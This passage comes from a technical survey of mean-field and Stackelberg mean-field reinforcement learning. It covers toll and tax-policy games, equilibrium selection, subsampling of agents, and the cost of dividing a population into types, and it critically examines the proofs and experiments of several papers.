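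Most of the conditions are familiar. Rewards and transitions must be smooth, every policy must lead to a steady state, and each follower must keep trying all actions. The followers' game must also be a contraction, which means that when the crowd responds to two different mean fields, the responses are closer together than the mean fields were. This ensures a single equilibrium. To guarantee the contraction, the algorithm gives followers a bonus for random behaviour, whose weight w must be large enough.

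In the toll game, w must be above 0.25. At that weight, 26% of drivers would still use the road at a toll of 1, even though the trip is worth less to them than they pay. The best toll against such drivers is about 0.77, and its expected revenue is 0.28. If the real drivers don't behave randomly, this toll earns only 0.18, compared with 0.25 at the true optimum. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the original game.

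The remaining condition, gradient alignment, is crucial. In AC-SMFG, the leader's update leaves out the crowd's reaction, like the second operator in the table. Gradient alignment requires this partial gradient to point in roughly the same direction as the full one, so that following it still improves the leader's objective. The toll game violates this condition because the full gradient is negative and the partial one is positive at any toll between 0.5 and 1. AC-SMFG would therefore raise the toll to 1.

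Gradient alignment also implies that the two gradients are zero at the same points, so wherever the leader cannot improve with a small change as a Stackelberg leader, it also cannot do so when it takes the crowd as given. The theorem therefore covers games in which moving first brings no advantage at such points, and excludes games like the toll road, where the leader's advantage comes from committing first.

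Zeng and colleagues rightly say that their condition is weaker than the assumptions of Cui and colleagues' convergence theorem. But in the example they give to show this, every follower moves to the same state whatever anyone does. The leader has no influence on the distribution at all, so the full and the partial gradient are identical. (The paper calculates that one is twice the other, a harmless slip.)

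### Three simulated markets

The experiments compare AC-SMFG with three other methods, using 20,000 iterations and 30 runs for each. The first trains the leader and the follower to convergence in turn, the second is the fictitious play of Cui and colleagues, and the third, ADAGE, simulates many agents and trains them with PPO.

In the market-entrance game, followers choose to buy or sell and prefer the less popular side, while the leader pays a bonus on one side to steer the market. AC-SMFG converged much faster than the other methods and reached a better result for the leader. In the shop game, followers want to be near a shop but away from crowds, and the leader opens a second shop. The leader learned much faster with AC-SMFG, though the followers learned slightly more slowly than with the other mean-field methods. When followers didn't mind crowds, the leader put its shop right next to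 the existing one. In the pricing game, firms manage inventories and the leader tries to steer them to a target level by changing a cost. AC-SMFG beat the other mean-field methods, but ADAGE, which uses neural networks, earned the leader a higher reward.

These results do little to show whether the algorithm can anticipate a crowd's reaction. In the market-entrance game, the leader's reward is the share of followers on the desired side, plus a small term that depends on its own action. If the crowd is held fixed, the leader's action changes only the small term, so the leader learns from that term and not from the followers. The runs also started with step sizes of 0.5 for the leader, 0.25 for the followers and the mean field, and 0.02 for the value estimates, which is the reverse of the order the theorem requires.

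### How many followers the limit needs

With a finite number N of followers, a proof must now bound two errors. One is how far the followers' strategies are from an equilibrium under any policy the leader might choose, and the other is how far the leader's policy is from optimal given the followers' responses. *Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (2026) proves that, in a model where firms differ, both errors vanish as N grows.

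Bensoussan and colleagues calculate how fast this happens in continuous time. In their model, followers learn about the leader's moves after a random delay that nobody else knows. The table shows how many times more followers their bounds require for a tenfold smaller error, if each follower's state has up to three dimensions or six:

| Case | Up to three dimensions | Six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
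| General case | 22 million | 100 billion |
| Controls don't affect the strength of the noise | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Delays take only discrete values | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Agents respond only to averages over the crowd | 100 | 100 |

(The first row assumes that the followers' starting states have finite fifth moments, which limits how common extreme values can be.)

The last row is the usual 1/√N rate. This rate requires the dynamics and costs to be linear in the distribution, and the distribution's effect to be separate from that of the states and controls. The other rows are slower mainly because they compare whole distributions. These are upper bounds, so a real system may converge much faster. Earlier work on nonlinear games of this kind often showed only that the error vanishes, without giving a rate.

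### Tax policy in a simulated economy

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models a government as the leader and households as the followers, and trains both in TaxAI, an economic simulator built on real data. The government sets taxes to increase GDP, and households decide how much to work and consume.

Stackelberg mean-field reinforcement learning alternates between the households and the government. All households share one policy network, which takes each household's situation as input, so rich and poor households can act differently. The networks that estimate values take the population's aggregate states and actions as input instead of each household's separately. When the government's tax policy is updated, the update samples the households' responses to the new tax but holds them fixed while computing the gradient.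 The government can therefore learn about reactions that appear in later periods, but it misses part of the immediate reaction.

The table compares the learned taxes with other policies, using average results from ten test runs. The Saez tax sets its rates with a formula from economics, based on how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. Each simulation lasts at most 300 years and ends early if the economy collapses.

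| Policy | GDP per head, 100 households | GDP per head, 1,000 households | Years, 100 households | Years, 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned taxes | 9.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 300 | 300 |
| Saez tax | 2.3 × 10¹² | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 300 | 101 |
| US federal tax | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 290 | 1 |
| No intervention | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 1.1 | 1 |

Mi and colleagues highlight a fourfold gain over the Saez tax and a nineteenfold gain over the US federal tax, and Rawat (2026) repeats these figures in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Both figures come from the runs with 100 households. With 1,000 households, the gain over the US tax is a factor of about 78 million, because the simulated economy collapses after one year under the US system. The real US economy has not collapsed under that system, so the simulator can be used to rank policies within the simulation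 but not to estimate how much a real country would gain.

The learned taxes weren't best on every measure. With 100 households, income was much more equal under the Saez tax, with a Gini index of 0.21 against 0.52 for the learned taxes (0 means perfect equality). A version of the AI Economist, an earlier system that trains a tax planner and its taxpayers together, achieved slightly higher welfare after first learning to imitate real behaviour, but it has no results for 1,000 households.

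The AI Economist's approach to the leader's learning problem would also help in the toll game. According to Rawat, its taxpayers first train under random taxes, and the planner starts learning only after that. An extra reward keeps the planner's taxes varied, so the taxpayers learn to respond to many tax rates.

Mi and colleagues also removed parts of their method. Without the leader-follower update, the government learns independently of the households' response. Without the mean field, the value networks must handle each household individually.

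| Version | Government's payoff, 100 | Government's payoff, 1,000 | Exploitability, 100 | Exploitability, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3,294 | 3,376 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| No leader-follower update | −448 | −856 | 3.161 | 1.213 |
| No mean field | −535 | −441 | 0.782 | 0.725 |
| Neither | −774 | −716 | 0.652 | 1.023 |

Both parts are clearly necessary in this setting. The exploitability figures are harder to interpret. At a Stackelberg solution, the followers should have nothing to gain by deviating, but the leader might. For example, an operator that has committed to a toll of 0.5 could still gain 0.25 by raising it to 1 after the drivers have chosen. A good Stackelberg solution can therefore have high exploitability if the measure includes the leader.

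### When the crowd has several equilibria

The toll road has only one equilibrium for each toll because drivers dislike crowds. A platform whose users benefit from each other can have more than one. Suppose joining is worth x, the share of people who have joined, and the fee is 0.5. If everyone joins, each gains 0.5, but if nobody joins, nobody wants to be first. Both are equilibria, so the platform earns 0.5 or nothing from the same fee.

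*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define the solution in such cases. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, followers are assumed to choose whatever is best for the leader, and in a weak one, whatever is worst for the leader. Methods that optimise the leader's policy and the followers' behaviour together, including that paper's, find the strong kind.

Li and colleagues show how costly this optimism can be. A leader chooses between two options, and two followers then play a game with two equilibria, which they can reach by both playing 0 or both playing 1:

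| Leader's option | Followers' equilibrium | Each follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both play 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 0 | both play 1 | 3 | −6 |
| 1 | both play 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | both play 1 | 100 | −200 |

An optimistic leader chooses option 1, hoping to lose 2, but loses 200 because the followers would much rather have 100 each than 1 each. A cautious leader chooses option 0 and never loses more than 6. Li and colleagues note that optimism is reasonable with a single follower, who is indifferent between its best actions and may as well pick the one the leader prefers. With several followers, the equilibrium that suits the leader may be worse for all of them.

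Planning for the worst can also make a leader too cautious. In the platform example, such a leader expects to earn nothing whatever it charges, because nobody joining is an equilibrium at any positive fee. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) suggests changing the followers' game instead. The leader adds an incentive term that makes the followers settle on the equilibrium it wants, and it learns both this term and its own decision without a model of the followers. The paper tests this on households that trade electricity with each other at prices set by a community manager. The platform could similarly promise to refund the fee and pay 0.1 on top if fewer than 60% of people join. Joining is then worthwhile whatever the others do, so everyone joins and the platform never has to pay.

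### When followers respond only approximately

Real followers rarely play an exact equilibrium, and small deviations can greatly change the leader's payoff. In another example from Li and colleagues, the only exact equilibrium has both followers choosing 0, where each gets a payoff of 0. The leader's best plan for that equilibrium earns 4. But if both followers choose very large numbers, each earns almost 1 and could gain only a tiny amount by changing. Then the same plan earns the leader about 0, while a plan made for approximate equilibria would earn 1.

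Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's value by the worst approximate equilibrium, and let the allowed deviation ε shrink to zero. They turn this into a problem with a penalty for leaving equilibrium, much like the single-level method above, except that the followers' behaviour is chosen to hurt the leader. Their analysis is heuristic, and they leave a complete solution for future work.

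Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, keep ε fixed, which allows for followers who are not perfectly rational. They prove that errors in the leader's model can cause a loss that doesn't vanish as the model approaches the truth. For example, if the model rates road A a cent better than road B when B is really a cent better, the leader expects every driver on the wrong road. The same happens if the error is a hundred times smaller. To address this, they make the leader more pessimistic by having it plan for a larger set of approximate equilibria than the model alone suggests. In the example, a leader that allows for deviations of two cents is prepared for drivers on either road.

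Mi and colleagues tested what happens when some households behave like households in real data instead of following the learned policy. They varied the share that followed it from 0% to 100% in a population of 100. GDP rose with this share, and the households that followed the policy had higher income, wealth and utility than the others. Mi and colleagues conclude that the government should encourage households to adopt the policy. But the government had learned its taxes assuming that every household responds well. If many don't, it could instead learn taxes that suit how they actually behave.

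## What if the influential agent sees only a sample of the population?

The major agents and leaders in the previous sections know how the whole population is distributed. But a dispatcher with a thousand warehouse robots may only have time to poll a few of them before each decision. Even one who sees every robot needs a table of Q-values that grows with the number of robots. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) proposes learning as if there were only k robots, then acting on a new random sample of k robots at every step.

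The inspiration comes from queueing theory, where a dispatcher who sends each job to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues avoids long queues far better than one who picks a single queue at random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (Anand and Qu, 2024) extended this idea to reinforcement learning for a team in which only the influential agent (the dispatcher) acts, while the newer method lets every agent act.

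### One global agent and many local agents

The model has one global agent and N local agents with a common goal. They are a major agent and N minor agents under other names, but with simpler connections. In each step, the states change as follows:

s_g′ ~ P_g(s_g, a_g) and s_i′ ~ P_l(s_i, s_g, a_i).

Here s_g and a_g are the global agent's state and action, and s_i and a_i are those of local agent i. The team's reward is

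r = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/N) Σᵢ r_l(s_i, s_g, a_i).

Each local agent responds to the global agent's state but not to the other local agents, and none of them can change the global agent's state. The global agent connects them only because its single state affects them all.

For example, a van serves couriers at two sites, A and B. In every step, the van and each courier choose where to be next. A courier earns 1 in each step it spends at the van's site and loses 0.1 when it changes sites. The team does best if everybody meets at the site where most couriers already are, so each courier's best move depends on where the others are, even though the couriers never affect each other directly.

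### A smaller table

From here on, k is the number of sampled agents, not the index of a type. Each courier has two states and two actions, so there are four combinations. An ordinary Q-table for a thousand couriers would have 4^1,000 entries. Mean-field Q-learning needs only one courier's combination and the distribution of the others over the four combinations. Anand and colleagues bound the size of this table by 4 × N⁴, or by 4 × k⁴ if it covers only k agents. These figures and those below leave out the van's states and actions, which multiply the size of every table by the same factor.

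| Local agents in the table | Bound on entries | Entries that can occur | 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 670 million | |
| k = 100 | 4 × 10⁸ | 690,000 | 0.10 |
| k = 10 | 4 × 10⁴ | 880 | 0.32 |

The bound is loose because it ignores the constraint that the four shares add up to 1. The table shrinks enormously with or without this constraint. But halving 1/√k to improve accuracy takes four times as many sampled agents and a table about 256 times as large. With five local states and three local actions, the same change would make the table about a billion times as large.

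The method works like this:

1. Choose k local agents, ignore the rest, and replace the average local reward with the average over these k.
2. For every entry in the table, simulate m possible next states and find the best Q-value in each. Set the entry to the current reward plus γ times the average of these values.
3. Repeat step 2 until the table hardly changes.
4. When acting, the global agent draws k local agents at random in every step and looks up its best action for that sample.
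5. Each local agent draws k − 1 others, looks up the best joint plan for the whole group, and carries out its own part.

Step 2 requires a simulator that can start from any state. Anand and colleagues also prove a version of their result for learning from recorded data.

They point out that if k grows like log N, the running time grows only like a power of log N. But the error then shrinks very slowly. If k is the natural logarithm of N, 1/√k is 0.38 for a thousand agents and still 0.22 for a billion.

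### The idea of the proof

The main theorem bounds the gap between the value of the best policy for the full system and the value of the learned policy by

r̃/(1 − γ)² × √( (N − k + 1)/(2Nk) × ln(…) ) + 4/√k,

where r̃ is the largest possible reward. The logarithm contains k, γ, r̃ and the numbers of states and actions, so the gap is of order 1/√k up to logarithmic factors, which the paper writes as Õ(1/√k). It doesn't grow with N. The proof has three steps.

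The first step compares Q-values for groups of different sizes. Let d be the fraction of one group whose states and actions would have to change for its distribution to match another group's. The average local rewards of the two groups then differ by at most 2d times the largest local reward. This difference can't grow later, because each local agent moves independently with the same probabilities. Adding up the discounted differences gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

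The next step is to bound d. A random sample of k agents typically differs from the population by an amount of order 1/√k. The factor (N − k + 1)/N shrinks the bound when the sample includes almost everyone.

The last step extends the loss from a single decision to the whole future, which multiplies it by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The simple connections help in the first step. In the model of Mondal and colleagues, agents react to the distribution, so a difference between two systems can grow by a factor of S_P in each time step, and the bound requires γS_P < 1. Here the factor is 1, so this condition always holds. The additive reward also automatically satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

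The bound is loose, like the others in this field. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, all agents have two states and two actions, and N is 1,000. No policy can then be more than 10 worse than the best one, but the bound is about 32 for a sample of 100 and falls below 10 only when the sample includes about 580 agents. With k = 10, the theorem also requires about 10¹⁵ simulated next states per table entry in every round, while the experiments used 20.

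The second step bounds the largest error in any single share and mistakenly treats d as half of that error, but d is half the sum of the errors in all the shares. If 100 combinations of state and action are equally common in a huge population, d is typically about 0.37 for a sample of 100 agents, whereas the formula gives at most 0.10 with 95% probability. A corrected bound is still of order 1/√k for a fixed number of combinations, but it grows much faster than logarithmically with that number. The claim that storing more types in the agents' states leaves the quality of the policy unaffected therefore doesn't follow.

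### When every agent draws its own sample

The step from one decision to the next has a more serious problem. The proof bounds the loss from a plan based on a single sample, but each agent draws its own sample when the policy runs.

Suppose there are 10,000 couriers, 5,000 at each site, and the sample size is 9,999, so each sample leaves out one courier. If the missing courier is at A, the sample has a majority at B, and vice versa. About half the couriers therefore see a majority at A and go there, while the other half go to B. Wherever the van goes, about half of them miss it. If they had all met at one site, the reward at the next step would have been 0.5 higher per courier, or 0.45 after discounting. The theorem's bound for this case is about 0.1.

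So the theorem, which is stated for every starting state, can't hold for all of them, even if the Q-values are exact. A larger sample doesn't help, because some agents will always disagree when the population is split evenly. The same problem arises when each agent in a team draws its own rule from a shared network.

The damage is limited to situations close to a tie. If 60% of 1,000 couriers are at A and the sample size is 101, only about 1.5% of samples have a majority at B. The agents would avoid the problem if they all acted on one shared sample, and Anand and colleagues describe variants with shared randomness in an appendix. Anand and Qu's earlier result doesn't have this problem because only the global agent acts.

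Separate samples also require a lot of communication. With 1,000 local agents and k = 100, the agents look up about 99,000 states per step, while a full count of the population would take 1,000 lookups. The method saves memory and training time, but it doesn't reduce what the agents have to observe.

### Seeing less and settling for an equilibrium

In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), the global agent observes only its own state and the states of k local agents. Each local agent observes only its own state and the global agent's state. All local agents use the same policy.

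Their algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Hold the local policy fixed and learn the global agent's best response to it, using a table for k simulated local agents.
2. Hold the global policy fixed and learn the local policy that responds best to it.
3. After each of these steps, compare the estimated value of the new pair of policies with the old value. Keep the new policy if it is better by more than 2η, discard it if it is worse by more than 2η, and otherwise stop.

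The tolerance η, of order 1/√k, allows for errors in learning the responses. In step 1, local actions are no longer choices, so the table contains only the distribution over local states. With two states and k = 100, there are just 101 such distributions.

Step 2 is harder because the global agent's next move depends on k local states, and a single local agent knows at most one of them. The algorithm therefore simulates k copies of the local agent and updates them one at a time, so that a standard single-agent method can learn the policy. But that method uses the states of all k copies, which a real local agent doesn't have. In the van example, a learner with access to all the copies could send each courier to the majority site, which a real courier can't identify. Anand and Karmarkar state that a suitable policy can be recovered from the simulated one, but an agent with less information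 can't always carry out the best plan for a learner with more.

### Why the alternation stops

All agents here receive the same reward, so if one side changes its policy and gains 5, the team gains 5. This makes it a potential game, with the team's total discounted reward as the potential function. Repeated best responses therefore can't go in circles as they did in the toll game, where the operator gains what the drivers lose.

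With rewards between 0 and r̃, the total discounted reward lies between 0 and r̃/(1 − γ). Each accepted change raises it by at least η, so there are at most r̃/(η(1 − γ)) accepted changes. Since η is of order 1/√k, the number of rounds grows at most like √k. When the algorithm stops, neither side has found an improvement larger than the tolerance, and the pair of policies is a 2η-Nash equilibrium.

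The tolerance in the theorem is far too large for practical use. With five local states, five global actions and γ = 0.95, as in the warehouse simulation described below, 2η exceeds the highest possible total reward unless the sample size k is above about 340,000. With a smaller sample, no improvement can pass the test, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns the random policies it started with. The simulations must have used a smaller tolerance.

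The definition of equilibrium requires that no single local agent can improve the team's reward by changing its policy alone. With 1,000 local agents, almost any local policy satisfies this condition, because each agent contributes only a thousandth of the local reward and the global agent rarely samples it. The guarantee is meaningful only if the local agents count as one player that changes their shared policy, which is how the algorithm treats them.

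### Why the result is not the optimum

The best policy for the whole team depends on the states of all the agents, which nobody in this setting observes. Even among the policies the agents can use, alternating improvements can get stuck. Suppose the van and the couriers choose sites as before, moving is free, and each courier's reward depends on both choices:

| | Courier at A | Courier at B |
|---|---|---|
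| Van at A | 2 | 1.5 |
| Van at B | 0 | 3 |

The algorithm starts with random policies, so half the couriers are at each site. The van earns the team 1.75 per courier at A and 1.5 at B, so it chooses A. The couriers then do best at A as well. With everyone at A, the reward is 2, and it would fall to 0 if only the van moved or to 1.5 if only the couriers moved. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, but the team could earn 3 if the van and the couriers moved to B together.

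Anand and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing everyone's actions jointly, though this makes the table larger. Anand and Karmarkar compare bounds on the number of samples the two methods need. With S local states and A local actions, the bound grows like k^(SA) for the joint method and like k^(2S + 4.5) for the alternating one. With two states and two actions, the exponents are 4 and 8.5, so the alternating method looks worse. With five states and three actions, they are 15 and 14.5. The comparison is biased towards the joint method, because its bound leaves out the repeated samples for each table entry. Even so, the alternating method helps most when local agents have many actions.

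### What the simulations show

Anand and colleagues ran two tests on a two-core computer with 12 GB of memory. In the first, a global agent and eight local agents move on a 6 × 6 grid, and the local agents earn extra reward when one of their coordinates matches the global agent's. The reward rose steadily with the sample size k and was only slightly lower for small samples than for all eight agents. Even without the global agent's states and actions, the exact table for eight agents would have at least 4 × 10¹³ entries, too many to fit in memory, so the researchers must have used a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe.

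The other test, the "Gaussian squeeze", represents controllers that send vehicles onto a road without overloading it. With eight local agents, small samples cut the computing time greatly. With 50, the reward rose as k increased. This test doesn't fit the theory, because the local agents affect the global state, which is the rounded average of their states. Under the published formulas, a local agent's action has no effect on any future state and can only add a cost, so choosing 0 is always best. A policy learned from a single agent should therefore do as well as one learned from 50, and the rise in reward doesn't follow from the formulas.

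The main simulation of Anand and Karmarkar is a better test of sampling. A dispatcher gives priority to one of five warehouse zones, based on the positions of k out of 1,000 robots. A robot earns 10 in the priority zone and at most 1 elsewhere, plus a small amount that depends on its action. Its attempts to move to a neighbouring zone succeed only about one time in ten, so the dispatcher does best by giving priority to zones where many robots already are. The experiment used sample sizes from 1 to 50, with 15 random seeds for each, 50 test runs per seed and 100 steps per run.

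Rewards generally rose with k, and so did computing time. A dispatcher with a sample of 35 chose the most crowded zone more than twice as often as one that polled a single robot, which is about what one would expect. If 40% of the robots are in one zone and 15% in each of the others, a single polled robot is in the most crowded zone 40% of the time, while the most common zone in a sample of 35 is the right one more than 90% of the time.

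The same paper also tests a version with neural networks, in which 500 robots move along a line in two clusters that initially contain 55% and 45% of them. The reward again rose as k increased from 1 to 75, with diminishing gains. That makes sense because the clusters are nearly equal in size. Most of the sample comes from the larger cluster 55% of the time for k = 1 and about 83% of the time for k = 75.

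In this test, however, the dispatcher learned from correct answers rather than from rewards. In training, it received the true most crowded zone and learned to predict that zone from the sample. The test therefore shows that larger samples give better predictions, but not whether the dispatcher can discover for itself what to do with them.

### What the model leaves out

The sampling results depend on how little the local agents interact. Major-minor mean-field control allows much more:

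| | Global and local agents | Major and minor agents |
|---|---|---|
| The influential agent's next state depends on | its own state and action | these and the mean field |
| Another agent's next state depends on | its own state and action and the global agent's state | these, the major agent's action and the mean field |
| Team reward | a global term plus an average of separate local terms | any Lipschitz function of the major agent's state and action and the mean field |

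The two roads from the first section don't fit the sampling model, because a driver's travel time depends on how many others are on the road. An epidemic doesn't fit either, because the risk of infection depends on the share of people who are ill. The model would fit the bridge operator if the travel time on each road were fixed, and it would fit a utility whose price affects each household separately.

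Sampling could also be less accurate if the agents interacted more. In the game of Yardim and colleagues, a small imbalance between two sides grows about fivefold per round. A simulated group of 100 agents starts with a larger imbalance than a population of 10,000, so it ends up on one side more than a round earlier. A policy learned from the group would therefore be timed wrongly for the population.

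Cui and colleagues have a near-optimality result for large finite teams, so Anand and Qu go too far when they write that earlier mean-field methods, including Cui and colleagues' method, do not converge to the optimal policy once there is a global agent. But nobody has proved that Cui and colleagues' training finds a near-optimal policy, whereas the table method provably finds the best policy for k agents, given enough samples.

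Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model agents that affect one another, without a global agent. Each agent's rewards and transitions depend on a weighted distribution of the others' states, in which, for example, nearby cars count more than distant ones. The weights come from a graphon, a function that gives the strength of the interaction between any two positions. Each agent samples κ others with probabilities proportional to these weights, so an ordinary average over the sample estimates the weighted distribution. The gap to the optimum is again of order 1/√κ, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulated warehouse, rewards rose steadily with κ.

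## How should a population be divided, and what does each division cost?

Sampling makes a table smaller by leaving agents out. The table's size also depends on how many groups the model distinguishes. A planner for a cooperative team needs a decision for every possible population distribution, so the number of these distributions roughly measures how large a table each division requires.

### Counting populations

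In the three-cell corridor, 100 interchangeable agents had 5,151 possible distributions, because n agents can be spread over three states in (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways. Splitting them into two types of 50 gives 1,326 distributions for each type. Any distribution of one type can occur with any distribution of the other, so there are 1,326² = 1,758,276 joint distributions.

| How the model divides 100 agents | Populations to cover |
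|---|---|
| One type | 5,151 |
| 99 and 1 | 15,150 |
| 90 and 10 | 276,276 |
| 50 and 50 | 1,758,276 |
| Five types of 20 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Every agent its own type | 3¹⁰⁰, or 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

Splitting off a small type is cheap by this measure, although small types are the ones that a mean field describes worst.

Major agents also add little computation, as long as there are few of them. Adding one with ten states beside the 100 minor agents multiplies the 5,151 cases by ten, but adding six multiplies them by a million. Ten traffic lights with two positions each have 1,024 combinations if the model treats them one by one, but only 11 cases if the lights are alike and drivers respond only to how many are green. The model can therefore treat a small type like this as a single major agent whose random state is the exact number of green lights, rather than as ten major agents or an infinitely large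 crowd.

For very large populations, the shares can take almost any value, and a table needs a grid. Cui and colleagues used up to 120 cells in their major-minor games, where minor agents had two states. If shares move in steps of 1/120, the grid grows with the number of minor states like this:

| Minor states | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 7,381 |
| 4 | 302,621 |
| 5 | 9.4 million |
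| 6 | 235 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ |

In the epidemic game of Cui and colleagues, a minor agent can face 144,000 situations. With five states of health instead of two, it could face 28 billion. Adding a second type squares the number of grid points, to 54 million for two types with three states each.

Some methods avoid this problem. The online mirror descent of Perolat and colleagues follows only the one path that the distributions take from a given start, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of types. The problem returns when policies have to react to the population, for example because a major agent or common noise makes the population's path random. A neural network can replace the table, but it still has to learn a function over the same space.

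### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Sorting agents into more types reduces the error from lumping unlike agents together. It also leaves fewer members in each type, so each type's average is noisier. To see how the two trade off, assume that the total error is

1/K + √(K/N)

for N agents in K types of equal size. No theorem gives this sum. The second term is the rate that Mondal and colleagues prove for equal types when agents respond to the joint distribution of types and states. The first is an assumption about how the agents differ. It suits agents who differ in a single trait, spread evenly between 0 and 1, because cutting that range into K intervals leaves differences of at most 1/K within a type.

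For 1,000 agents, the formula gives:

| Types | Lumping error | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best K is the cube root of 4N, which is about 16 here and only about 159 for a million agents.

The best number of types, K, depends on the assumptions. If agents respond to each type's own distribution, the random error becomes K√(K/N), and the best choice is three types, with an error of 0.50. Sixteen types would then give twice the error of one. If agents differ in two traits instead of one, 1/√K is a better estimate of the lumping error, and the best K is about 32. If the population consists of two kinds of agent, the lumping error disappears at K = 2, so further types only add noise.

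The random term can also be too large, because it adds up the errors in every type's shares. If drivers care only about the total number of vehicles on a road, the relevant fluctuation is in the total share, and it is at most 0.5/√N however many types the model distinguishes.

### Do extra types cost only computation?

Subramanian and colleagues write that the only drawback of using more types is more computation, which is reasonable if data is unlimited. The formula above seems to contradict this, but it isn't a fair test because agents in multi-type Q-learning observe their neighbours' actual mean actions instead of replacing them with a limit. An average over three neighbours is exact for those three, even though it is a noisy estimate of the average over a large type.

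With limited data, dividing a population into more types is not necessarily better. An agent with 12 neighbours and three possible actions can encounter 91 different mean actions if it treats the neighbours as one type. With two types of six there are 784 combinations of mean actions, with four types of three 10,000, and with 12 types 531,441. If all combinations were equally common, an agent that learns for 10,000 steps would see each one about 110 times with one type and about once with four types. With 12 types it would never see most of them. A neural network can generalise between similar combinations, but it has to learn which differences matter from the same data.

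In *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) trained 1,000 or 2,000 agents whose rewards, and in some games dynamics, differed slightly. One algorithm learned a single policy for all agents, and another learned a separate policy for each. Separate policies avoid, in principle, the error from treating different agents as identical, but they had trouble converging, while the shared policy quickly reached low exploitability.

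In a simulated taxi game with more than a billion states, they also gave the shared network each agent's identity as an extra input. This network learned more slowly and ended up with lower rewards than the one without the input, even though a network can in principle learn to ignore an input that doesn't help. Training a separate network for each of the 1,000 taxis did worst. None of these tests used mean actions by type, so they don't directly refute Subramanian and colleagues, but they show that finer distinctions can make the learned policy worse as well as slower to compute.

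### How many samples several types need

For games, Huang and colleagues give an upper bound on the data a learner needs. The learner is given the rewards and a list of candidate models of how agents move, one of which is correct. In each round, it fixes a policy for the whole population, which makes the round a single-agent problem. It then sends one deviating agent to collect trajectories and eliminates the candidates that don't fit them.

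In each round, the algorithm chooses a policy that either is an approximate equilibrium or lets it eliminate at least half the remaining candidate models. If the candidates' predictions differ enough under some policy, the algorithm uses that policy. Otherwise, it constructs a "bridge policy", which is nearly an equilibrium of a central model that most remaining candidates resemble under the bridge policy. If the true model is also close to the central model, the bridge policy is nearly an equilibrium of the true game, and the search ends. If not, the data rule out the central model and every candidate near it. A list of a million candidates therefore lasts at most 20 or so rounds.

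With one type and a game of H steps, the number of trajectories is at most of order

(H⁷/ε²) × (1 + L_r H)² × d × log³(number of candidates),

where ε is the desired accuracy, L_r limits how strongly rewards react to the crowd, and d is at most the number of states times the number of actions. With K types, the bound gains the factor of K² mentioned earlier, because the learner has to solve the merged game to an accuracy of ε/K.

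The number d also becomes a sum over types. If all types have equally many states and actions, the bound on the number of trajectories therefore grows at least like K³, making it at least about a thousand times larger for ten types than for one. The logarithm also grows if each type has its own list of candidates.

These are upper bounds, so learning may need far less data in practice. For the three-cell corridor with ten steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and rewards that don't depend on the crowd, the formula gives 6 billion trajectories for one type, leaving out the logarithm and constants.

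The list of candidates can again become very long. If the transitions can be any Lipschitz function of the distribution, the list has to allow for a separate guess in every part of the space of distributions, so the logarithm of its length can grow exponentially with the number of states. This logarithm stays manageable if the transitions depend only on an average, or if a neural network with a moderate number of parameters describes them.

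Cooperative problems can be harder to learn than games. Huang and colleagues construct a cooperative problem with finitely many states in which learning the best policy takes a number of samples exponential in the number of states. A planner may have to explore every kind of population distribution to find the best one, while a game only requires finding a policy that is a best response to the distribution it produces.

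The algorithm for games needs exponential computation but only a moderate amount of data. A faster heuristic, tested on a synthetic example, relies on a solver that returns an equilibrium for any known model.

### Sorting agents into types

Often the types are obvious, as with cars and lorries, but how each type behaves may still be unknown. *Data-Driven Network LQG Mean Field Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2026) studies agents in known classes whose dynamics are unknown. In one special case, all agents track a weighted average of the class means. The model still needs every class's own mean, because the classes move differently and the weighted average alone doesn't determine how the class means will change.

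If nobody knows the types, an algorithm can cluster agents by their behaviour, as multi-type Q-learning does with K-means.

A modeller can also store an agent's type as a fixed part of its state, but Laurière notes that this is exact only for infinite populations. If each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1% chance of being a van, there are ten vans on average, with a standard deviation of about three.

Merging types in this way also makes a table larger. Two types with three states each become one population with six states, and 100 agents can be spread over six states in 96.6 million ways. That is 55 times as many as for two separate types of exactly 50 agents each, because the merged table also covers other splits, such as 70 agents of one type and 30 of the other.

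### Measuring how unlike the agents are

Instead of deciding in advance whether agents are similar enough, Yardim and He measure it. They turn any game with N players into a mean-field game by averaging the players' reward and transition functions, both over all the players and over all ways of swapping the others around. They then extend the averaged functions smoothly to infinite populations. Two numbers describe how far the original game is from this average:

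- α is the largest difference between any agent's transition probabilities and the average ones, and lies between 0 and 2.
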